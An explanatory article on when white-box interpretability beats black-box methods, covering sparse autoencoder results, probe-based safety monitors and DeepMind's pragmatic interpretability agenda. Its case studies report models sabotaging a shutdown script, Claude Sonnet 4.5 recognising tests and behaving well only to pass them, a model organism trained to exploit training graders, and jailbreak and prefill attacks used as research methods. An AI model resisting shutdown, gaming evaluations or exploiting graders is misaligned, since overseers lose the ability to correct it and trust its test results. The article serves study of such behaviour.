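# Choosing interpretability problems where access to a model's internals beats black-box methods

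## Internal access, simple baselines and the sparse autoencoder results

Interpretability researchers try to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Those in the best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the explanation in the model's internals, which are its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes each time it processes a text). Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but they are hard to understand because nobody designed them to mean anything to a person.

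A white-box method reads or changes a model's internals, while a black-box method uses only its inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher using a black-box method might reword a prompt to see whether the answer changes, or read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Black-box methods take little work and are often enough, so a researcher who uses a white-box method needs to show what the extra work achieved. Researchers usually do this by comparing the new method on the same task with a baseline, a simpler method that it must beat.

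Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, spent much of 2025 urging researchers to consider whether access to a model's internals would beat black-box methods when choosing problems. His team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, a white-box technique, and then found that they performed worse than a much older and simpler technique.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

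Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of a few thousand numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have often found that a concept the model uses corresponds to a direction in that space, and the field's main techniques depend on this.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It learns a vector w from labelled examples, with one weight per activation dimension, and scores a new activation x by the dot product w · x. For example, if a probe is trained to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, a high score flags a prompt as harmful.

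A steering vector changes a model's activations instead of reading them. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction w to the activation x, so that x becomes x + αw. Adding a direction for baseball should make the model respond to a request for a poem with a poem about baseball. The simplest way to compute w, called difference in means, is to take the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not.

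Unlike both recipes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the concept first. It is a small network that approximates each activation x as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands or more. An encoder computes the strength of every feature, z = f(Ex + b), where f sets most entries to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that grows with the number of features in use. Each column of D is a candidate concept, and people or another language model guess its meaning from the texts that activate it. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and when it amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

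In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had entered the field hoping to understand neural networks completely, or nearly so. His work on a small model trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face) gave this hope some support. By studying the model's weights, he had worked out its whole algorithm, which used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. The same approach didn't work on large language models, which represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. SAEs seemed to offer a way to separate these concepts and list them. Researchers could then trace how one concept feeds into another, and the list might include concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song about the field's quarrels,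 says that people nearly equated interpretability with SAEs from May 2024 to March 2025.

Nobody could check the list, though, because no independent record exists of the concepts a language model actually uses. Researchers relied instead on proxies such as reconstruction error, or how easily a person could label the features. The DeepMind team wanted a harder test, reasoning that SAEs should already enable something that was impossible without them if they were ever going to serve the ambitious goals.

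### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published their test in March 2025, in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful aim from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Harmful prompts were labelled "harmful" even when they contained a successful jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

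Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team made both kinds harder to recognise by adding jailbreaks to the harmful prompts and, for the harmless ones, putting alarming text inside instructions that defused it, such as a request to count the words. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples tested the classifiers out of distribution, on data unlike the training data. They came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks and two defusing instructions that did not appear in training.

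The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on this last set. A classifier can learn both the true signal and spurious correlations in the training source, and both will still hold in new data of the same kind. An ordinary "dense" probe has a weight for every dimension, so it can learn either. A sparse probe uses only a handful of SAE features. If harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts like danger and violence, and if the SAE has found those concepts, then a sparse probe should rely on them and have little capacity left to fit incidental formatting.

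The dense linear probe instead generalized better than the probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The team measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 features fitted the training set and handled new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set.

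The original SAEs had never been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team suspected the test was unfair and fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half the gap. The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. With the original SAEs, this lowered scores by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 out of distribution. The SAE was therefore discarding information about harmful intent, which mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts and seems to explain some of the remaining gap.

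Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that people would probably be more impressed by the 99.9% figure than they should be. People write jailbreaks to get past a model's refusals, and hardly anyone had yet had the chance to write one to get past a probe.

The SAEs did help find flaws in the training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The dense probe outperformed the SAE method, but its score therefore depended partly on what the SAEs had revealed. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

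They also came to doubt their own premise, because harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE would offer no short list of features to build on. A perfect SAE would also represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones. A commenter on the post added that a sparse probe can compute only a subset of what a dense probe can, from an input that has already lost information. The model's concept of harm may also differ slightly from the benchmark's, and a probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's concept. The commenter thought it fairer to test whether SAE features predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. That is a good objection to using the experiment to judge what SAEs find. It is a weaker defense of SAEs as a safety tool, because a developer who wants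 to catch harmful requests wants to apply their own definition of harm.

### More datasets, and random dictionaries

Results from one task on one model are limited evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) covers 113 classification datasets, from front-page headlines to logical entailment. The experiments were mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with a replication on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the paper's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two studies are not fully independent.

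Their "quiver of arrows" design imitates how a practitioner would choose a probe. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on raw activations, kept the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the quiver. If SAEs help, the second score should be higher. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried harder conditions, since an advantage in generalising should show when data are poor. They cut training sets to as few as two examples and skewed the classes as far as 95 to 5, but the SAE probes still added nothing on average. When they corrupted up to half the labels or shifted the test data, they no longer used validation scores to choose a probe and instead compared an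 SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better. For example, an SAE feature for "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase.

In the same paper, the measured advantage of SAE probes depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that collect information from every token of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they read only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used all tokens. That figure fell to 8.7% once the baseline had a comparable way to use all tokens. An SAE feature also led the researchers to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as grammatical, but they later found that plain logistic regression picked out such sentences too. They grant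 that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

By 2026 other researchers were asking whether the usual scores show that an SAE has learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Under realistic conditions, with some features common and most rare, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%.

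On real models, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose parts they had fixed at random values. The closest match was a "soft-frozen" version, whose feature directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. It scored 0.87 to the trained SAEs' 0.90 on how well a language model could explain the features, 0.69 to 0.72 on probing with single features, and 0.73 to 0.72 on editing facts through the features.

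The soft-frozen directions were only partly random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a vector can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different direction, so training had room to find real structure. Fully frozen directions did worse on some measures, explaining 58% of the variance against 85% and scoring about 0.6 on editing, but even they did equally well at one setting of single-feature probing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability scores close to those from trained models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited the standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Korznikov and colleagues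 criticise the metrics and expressly decline to condemn SAEs as such, but their work does explain how the field could spend years improving its scores without making much progress on tasks like harmful intent.

### Steering, and a reply

SAEs were also well known for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wide range of detection and steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. For detection, a method had to recognise text containing the concept. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer, and a language model judged whether the answer contained the concept, still followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2 and penalises failure on any of the three. The table gives averages for some of the methods.

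| Method | What it uses | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | Activations | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | Activations | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training data | Activations | 0.917 | 0.157 |
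| Linear probe | Activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Text only | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it. In the two SAE rows, choosing the feature with training data instead of relying on its published label raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but does not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to bad labels.

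Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took up that point in *Steering LLMs?*, claiming in the subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches in each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, which is far above difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that the SAEs still did worse than prompting.

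The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE score comes from concepts selected because an SAE feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. The reply shows that SAEs contain some directions that steer well and that AxBench understated this. It does not show that an SAE will have a good direction for a concept someone needs, and finding the good ones took labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and see its value in research, as a check that a feature means what its label suggests.

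A linear probe is a white-box method because it is trained and run on activations. In the harmful-intent experiment and across the 113 datasets, every method tested used activations, so the results favor a simple white-box method over an elaborate one and are not a defeat for looking inside models. AxBench did include black-box methods, with mixed results. Prompting steered models better than every method that edits activations. At detection, the best white-box methods scored slightly higher than a prompted language model and less than 0.03 higher than word counts, though the test texts were machine-written and may have had telltale vocabulary.

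### What the DeepMind team decided

In the same March 2025 post, the team announced that it was deprioritising basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing result would not have been enough to change course. But the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench, and a failed attempt to use SAEs to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge were also discouraging, and the team could find few clear successes to weigh against them. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it should not be so hard to find cases where SAEs beat baselines. Cost also counted against SAEs. Potts estimates that training DeepMind's public collection of SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in computing, whereas linear probes are cheap enough to train by the thousand.

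The team guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but it did not call them useless or say that others should stop working on them. It kept them as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour before anyone has a hypothesis about the cause. It said it could not tell which of their flaws were fundamental and which might be fixable. The team also kept studying model internals, and its next subjects included models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written the post "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field, and that people often misread it as saying SAEs do not work. He had given up the hope that one technique would make everything else in interpretability easier, and in December 2025 the team developed that change of mind into a general approach to choosing projects, which it called pragmatic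 interpretability.

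## How to pick a problem that needs internal access

The DeepMind team set out this approach in two posts. In the main one, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it advised researchers to start with a theory of change, an explanation of how their work could help make advanced AI safe. They then choose a North Star, a stepping-stone goal that would bring that outcome closer, and look for a proxy task, an objective task on today's models whose result tracks progress towards the North Star. They also ask whether interpretability researchers have an advantage on the problem, and once they start work, they first try the methods that take the least effort. The order of these steps can vary. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the posts came out, Nanda described the choice as a series of filters and considered researchers' advantage before the proxy task.

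### From a safety goal to a task

Suppose the theory of change is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. One possible North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody has such a system to study, so the proxy task uses a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known trait. One group trains a model to have a secret goal, and another group tries to find the goal without being told what it is.

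Detecting deception is another North Star under the same theory. A researcher might try to detect lies that a model tells in ordinary use, such as when someone asks whether it faked a test. This is harder to set up because someone must first find natural examples and show that they are probably deception. The team thinks it would be reasonable to wait for better examples.

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether solving it would convince you that you had made progress on the North Star. Its own early work on SAEs fails this test. The team spent months of 2024 lowering reconstruction error but could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. The hidden-goal task is a better proxy, but still imperfect. When Marks and colleagues ran a version of it, the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated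 text search. The DeepMind team admired the work but was unsure that such a search would succeed on a real case.

If the aim is to understand something, the proxy task can be to make a prediction that might turn out false, rather than to do well on a benchmark. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses requests, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful ones.

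How much baselines matter depends on what a project contributes. A researcher who offers a new method has to compare it with existing ones, while one who offers an explanation mainly has to show that it predicts something non-trivial. The team thinks that most safety-relevant contributions are currently methods, because facts about today's models may not hold for later ones.

### Where interpretability researchers have an edge

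The most obvious advantage is experience working with internals. This experience helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers struggle to write tests realistic enough to fool a capable model, but a steering vector can suppress that recognition directly. Experience with internals helps little when a developer can fix a fault by improving the training data, which the team thinks is often possible.

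Interpretability researchers are also used to investigating one behaviour in depth, with whatever tools help. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether it was scheming or confused, and they might find out by studying that incident closely. They could not prove with the same effort that the model never deceives anyone, because that claim covers every situation it could face.

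Such investigations require people who can test rival explanations without a known answer to check them against. That skill is well suited to finding out whether self-preservation drives a model to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. It adds little when the goal is a higher score on a task with known answers, because ordinary machine learning can optimise for the score.

The team also claims that internal access beats black-box methods for qualitative insight, meaning picking out the few factors that mattered most in a particular case. It thinks a neural network has some legible structure, which explains the main drivers of behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers have made little progress on. A tool that captures only the legible structure might show why a model resisted shutdown, but it could not reliably estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate.

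Some tools can also turn up hypotheses nobody had in mind, which the team calls unsupervised discovery. While studying hallucinations with SAEs, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across, by accident, features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a given person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have responded "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to a simple question. If you can already name the concept you want, collecting labelled examples and training a probe is usually better, as the harmful-intent experiment showed.

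### "Mechanistic or interpretability"

Once the task is chosen, the team recommends spending a few days on simple methods and developing new ones only after those fail. The simple methods include prompting, steering, probing, reading the chain of thought, and prefill attacks, in which the researcher forces the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. The team recommends trying these first even to people who chose a problem because they thought only methods that use internals would work on it, since they may be wrong.

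The team uses a two-by-two table to place this work. The examples in the cells below come from its discussion.

| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability: using activations to explain an answer | Model internals: probes for monitoring, steering vectors for control |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability: reading the chain of thought, prefill attacks | Standard machine learning: training for better outward behaviour |

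The team used to do only work that was both mechanistic and interpretability, the top-left cell. It now describes its scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", which covers every cell except the bottom right. It changed its mind largely because work in the two neighbouring cells had produced good results. Anthropic's researchers had suppressed evaluation awareness by steering, without explaining much about the model, and the DeepMind team had explained a case of shutdown resistance using only the chain of thought and edited prompts. The team had also expected work on internals to be inherently more rigorous, but no longer does.

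The advice therefore also covers problems that don't require internal access. A researcher can follow every step and find that a reworded prompt solves the task, which the team would count as a success. Anyone who wants a problem that does require internal access also has to ask what stops black-box methods from working. The obstacle might be training data that nobody can change, or just cost.

### A project where the data cannot change

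Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in a project supervised by the DeepMind team. The project aimed to improve safety by giving developers more direct control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Sometimes that dataset contains a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove. For instance, a highly capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when those hints are present.

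The ultimate goal was to control what a model learns when a misleading cue has to stay in the training data. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang used data in which every training example carried such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning to rely on it without changing the data. If even a few examples lacked the cue, the model could learn from them that the cue was unreliable. When every example has it, the data fit both the rule the developer wants and the rule that relies on the cue, so something other than the data has to favour the intended rule.

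This is a task for people who work with internals, but it still took several attempts. Casademunt and Juang tried removing unwanted concept directions from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. That didn't work. They also went through several candidate datasets.

They settled on removing the unwanted concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that together represent the concept, the activation x becomes x − VVᵀx, which has no component along any of them. The model then can't reduce its training error by using the concept at that point in the network, so training should push it towards a solution that doesn't need the concept. They used this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

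The team expects that any intervention of this kind will break under enough training pressure. It is most hopeful about cases where two solutions fit the data about equally well and a small push can decide between them. Using internals this way would also require developers to change their training software considerably, so the benefit would need to be large.

### When the advantage is cost

To stop people from using a model to make weapons or attack computer systems, a developer has to monitor a vast number of conversations. The usual black-box monitor is a second language model that reads the text. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first such system raised compute costs by 23.7%.

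A probe needs much less compute than a separate classifier because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed to reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with open models. A linear probe that reads all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 dimensions per layer, needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

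Developers can use the probe as a first filter and send suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In an earlier study of such systems, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gave the total cost as

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ is the cost of running the first stage on everything, C₂ is the cost of running the second stage on everything, and f is the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage.

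*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives enough figures to estimate how much compute the probe saved. Let C₂ equal 1. In a version without probes, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final version used a probe, which needed almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier total, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the saving comes from no longer running a language model as the first stage. Anthropic puts the extra compute for the final system at about 1%.

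A probe can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a language-model classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The probe they selected had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. They write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their main results table lists its error rate as 2.50%, higher than Flash's. A combined system that used Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain had a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars.

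A monitoring system can use a lot of compute even when its first stage uses little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own training and evaluation runs. Classifiers on activations check every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use far more compute. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the runs it monitors.

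### Projects that begin with curiosity

In an exploratory project, the researcher follows their curiosity and only later looks for a proxy task to check their findings. The DeepMind team advises starting in a setting where discoveries are likely to matter for several reasons, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception in deployed models. It advises against exploring in toy models, very small language models or model organisms, because a researcher can easily end up studying quirks of an artificial set-up. It will accept a project on one of these if the North Star and proxy task are convincing enough.

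Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared that model's predictions at each token with those of the base model, the version before reasoning training. The predictions were similar at most tokens but differed substantially at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its work.

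When Venhoff and Arcuschin made the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking too. Perhaps it already had the skill and lacked only the ability to tell when to use it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to trigger backtracking with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this task in advance, but it could have shown their explanation to be wrong.

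The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. It recommends that researchers stop every few days to ask what the main idea is, and look for a proxy task at the end, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, the team recommends moving on or extending the project once with a new deadline. The team is less strict in its answer to critics, where it says researchers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they see progress, provided they decide to do so deliberately.

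Jack Lindsey, who leads a small team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final validation but not especially helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. One project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. They had an objective task only after that, which was to test whether holding activations high along that direction made a model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

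A strict two-week limit could have ended that project too early, and the DeepMind team accepts that choosing a task at the start might not have worked. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good research taste and partly to early access to new models and private training data, where much is left to discover. Most researchers lack this access, so they have more reason to set deadlines. But both sides argue from projects that succeeded, so it is hard to say how long to persist with one that hasn't yet.

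### How the procedure fails

The team acknowledges that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In the team's example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Overfitting of this kind shows up when the test conditions change. Kramár and colleagues found problems with two probes that tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed. The simplest linear probe they tested averages its score over all tokens in a prompt. It missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where a few harmful tokens barely affect the average. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

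The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could mislead them and to replace it if it stops tracking the North Star. This is sensible, but such a failure can be hard to detect because the North Star usually concerns models that don't exist yet. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, raises a related worry that "the metric moved" will become the only recognised form of progress. Work on internals takes extra effort that black-box baselines don't, and if it must always beat them, the research that produced the most understanding may not survive. Proxy tasks such as finding a hidden goal partly address this worry because they test understanding directly, but it still applies to any project whose only result is a better score.

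Researchers can also drift for months without a task. A warning sign is that they can describe their findings only in the field's own terms. The team considers a "causally meaningful" SAE feature with a label suggesting evaluation awareness to be weak evidence. It is more impressed if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model attempts blackmail. The team itself drifted somewhat while reading training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, and found the work much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

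Another risk is choosing a problem that better data would solve. With such a problem, the advantage of using internals disappears once the baseline is allowed to edit the training set. Emergent misalignment may be one, because developers often know which training examples are harmful. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) uses training data that are half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat, and its alternatives to CAFT include either deleting the bad answers or replacing them with corrected ones. A developer who can do either may not need CAFT. CAFT is needed for cues that nobody can edit out, such as a model's awareness that it is in training, so preventing emergent misalignment is useful evidence only if the method also works on those cues.

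## What happened when internal access was compared with simpler methods

A fair comparison between white-box and black-box methods requires both sides to have the same information. A team with a model's weights and its training data may succeed only because of the data. Both sides also need similar effort and money, since a tool tuned for months will usually beat one tried for an afternoon. Success should be measured by something that makes sense to people outside interpretability, such as how often a model shuts down when told to. Most of the comparisons below fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

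### The shutdown script

Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models maths problems to solve in a simulated computer and told them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did this often and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. The DeepMind team wanted to know whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

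Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the investigation. In the team's version, the model ran a command called next_task to get each problem and could submit its answers only at the end. On the third call, a message said that the next call would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that call at once and lose its work. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, even a quick look at the files, so its figures overstate sabotage. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the opening instructions told it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, the rate rose to 84%.

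The team then read the chains of thought from the runs that still failed. All of them included a statement that Gemini needed to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of them, there was also speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team hypothesized that Gemini had two conflicting orders and couldn't determine which took priority.

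To test this, the team rewrote the instructions so that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. As a control, the team used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

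The rewritten prompt also told Gemini to keep calling next_task, because the model sometimes stopped issuing commands as a mistaken way of accepting a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. The control is clearer evidence because it removed the conflict without rewording the instructions.

A thousand runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound of 3/n. The Google DeepMind team expected that resistance might return in a modified environment or a larger sample. Palisade's clarified prompts had already failed to eliminate it, and DeepMind found them less effective than its own. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted even under DeepMind's instructions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers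 the guess that coding models seek out anything resembling a coding puzzle, but the team couldn't really investigate this because the models are closed.

A commenter argued that the shutdown post missed the point because a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already using the kind of reasoning that makes people worry about power-seeking AI, and a clear instruction may only override that reasoning temporarily. One of the investigators replied that instruction-following and narrow reasoning about the task explain everything observed, though a more general drive might also exist. Both accounts predict that models will obey clear instructions, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It does count against the alarming interpretation that the models have a strong survival drive.

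The team never tried a white-box method on this problem. Such methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the team stopped once the simple approach worked. The case therefore shows that black-box methods can be enough to answer an important question about a frontier model, but it doesn't show what studying Gemini's activations would have added.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

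Changing the prompt is less useful when the model treats the whole situation as a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs of this recognition. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, SAE features for concepts like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and responded to emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The researchers then steered against such features. They also steered with vectors made from contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives the example of one prompt that introduces a fictional scenario and another that introduces a real one. Subtracting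 the resulting vector pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that steering made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, and in some cases more likely to misbehave, in honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and longer auditing conversations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* puts the measured rate of misalignment at roughly 8%. It also says the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, so SAEs again failed to beat a simpler white-box method.

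The obvious black-box alternative is to write more realistic tests. The DeepMind team thinks this won't be enough. It argues that models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing tests, and that more capable models will probably recognise tests that took more effort too. The team describes steering as having different weaknesses and as a way to make existing tests usable again. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show how much the same effort spent on realism would have achieved.

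There is also a more basic doubt about what the 8% means. Suppose the vector is a mixture, w = t + g, where t represents "this is a test" and g represents something like "behave well". Subtracting w removes both, so the steered model might misbehave because it has lost g, even if the unsteered model would have behaved well in real use. The prompts could easily produce such a mixture, because a model may associate tests of this kind with AI safety and good conduct.

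Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size makes the model misbehave. It wouldn't rule out a mixture, because a random vector is unlikely to contain much of g. Trying many vectors for test recognition is more informative. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told the DeepMind team that many of these vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have stopped the remarks without removing the recognition. Alternatively, the vectors that did produce blackmail may have contained something extra. The DeepMind team calls this an important confound to check but doesn't think it explains the Sonnet result.

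Steering can be checked more directly on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. Hua and others trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Since the researchers know how such a model behaves when it thinks it is in real use, they can see whether steering brings out that behaviour or something worse. Nobody has that knowledge about Sonnet 4.5, so although the steering result is strong evidence that the original 0% was unreliable, it is weaker evidence that the true rate was anywhere near 8%.

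Anthropic has continued to need such methods, and it inhibited representations of evaluation awareness again when assessing a later Claude model. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

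### Hidden goals and secrets

When researchers plant a goal or a secret in a model, they know the right answer and can compare methods by how often each one finds it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in its training. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, which contained suspicious documents. The fourth team had neither and could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Because the successful teams had both advantages, the result can't show how much the weights contributed.

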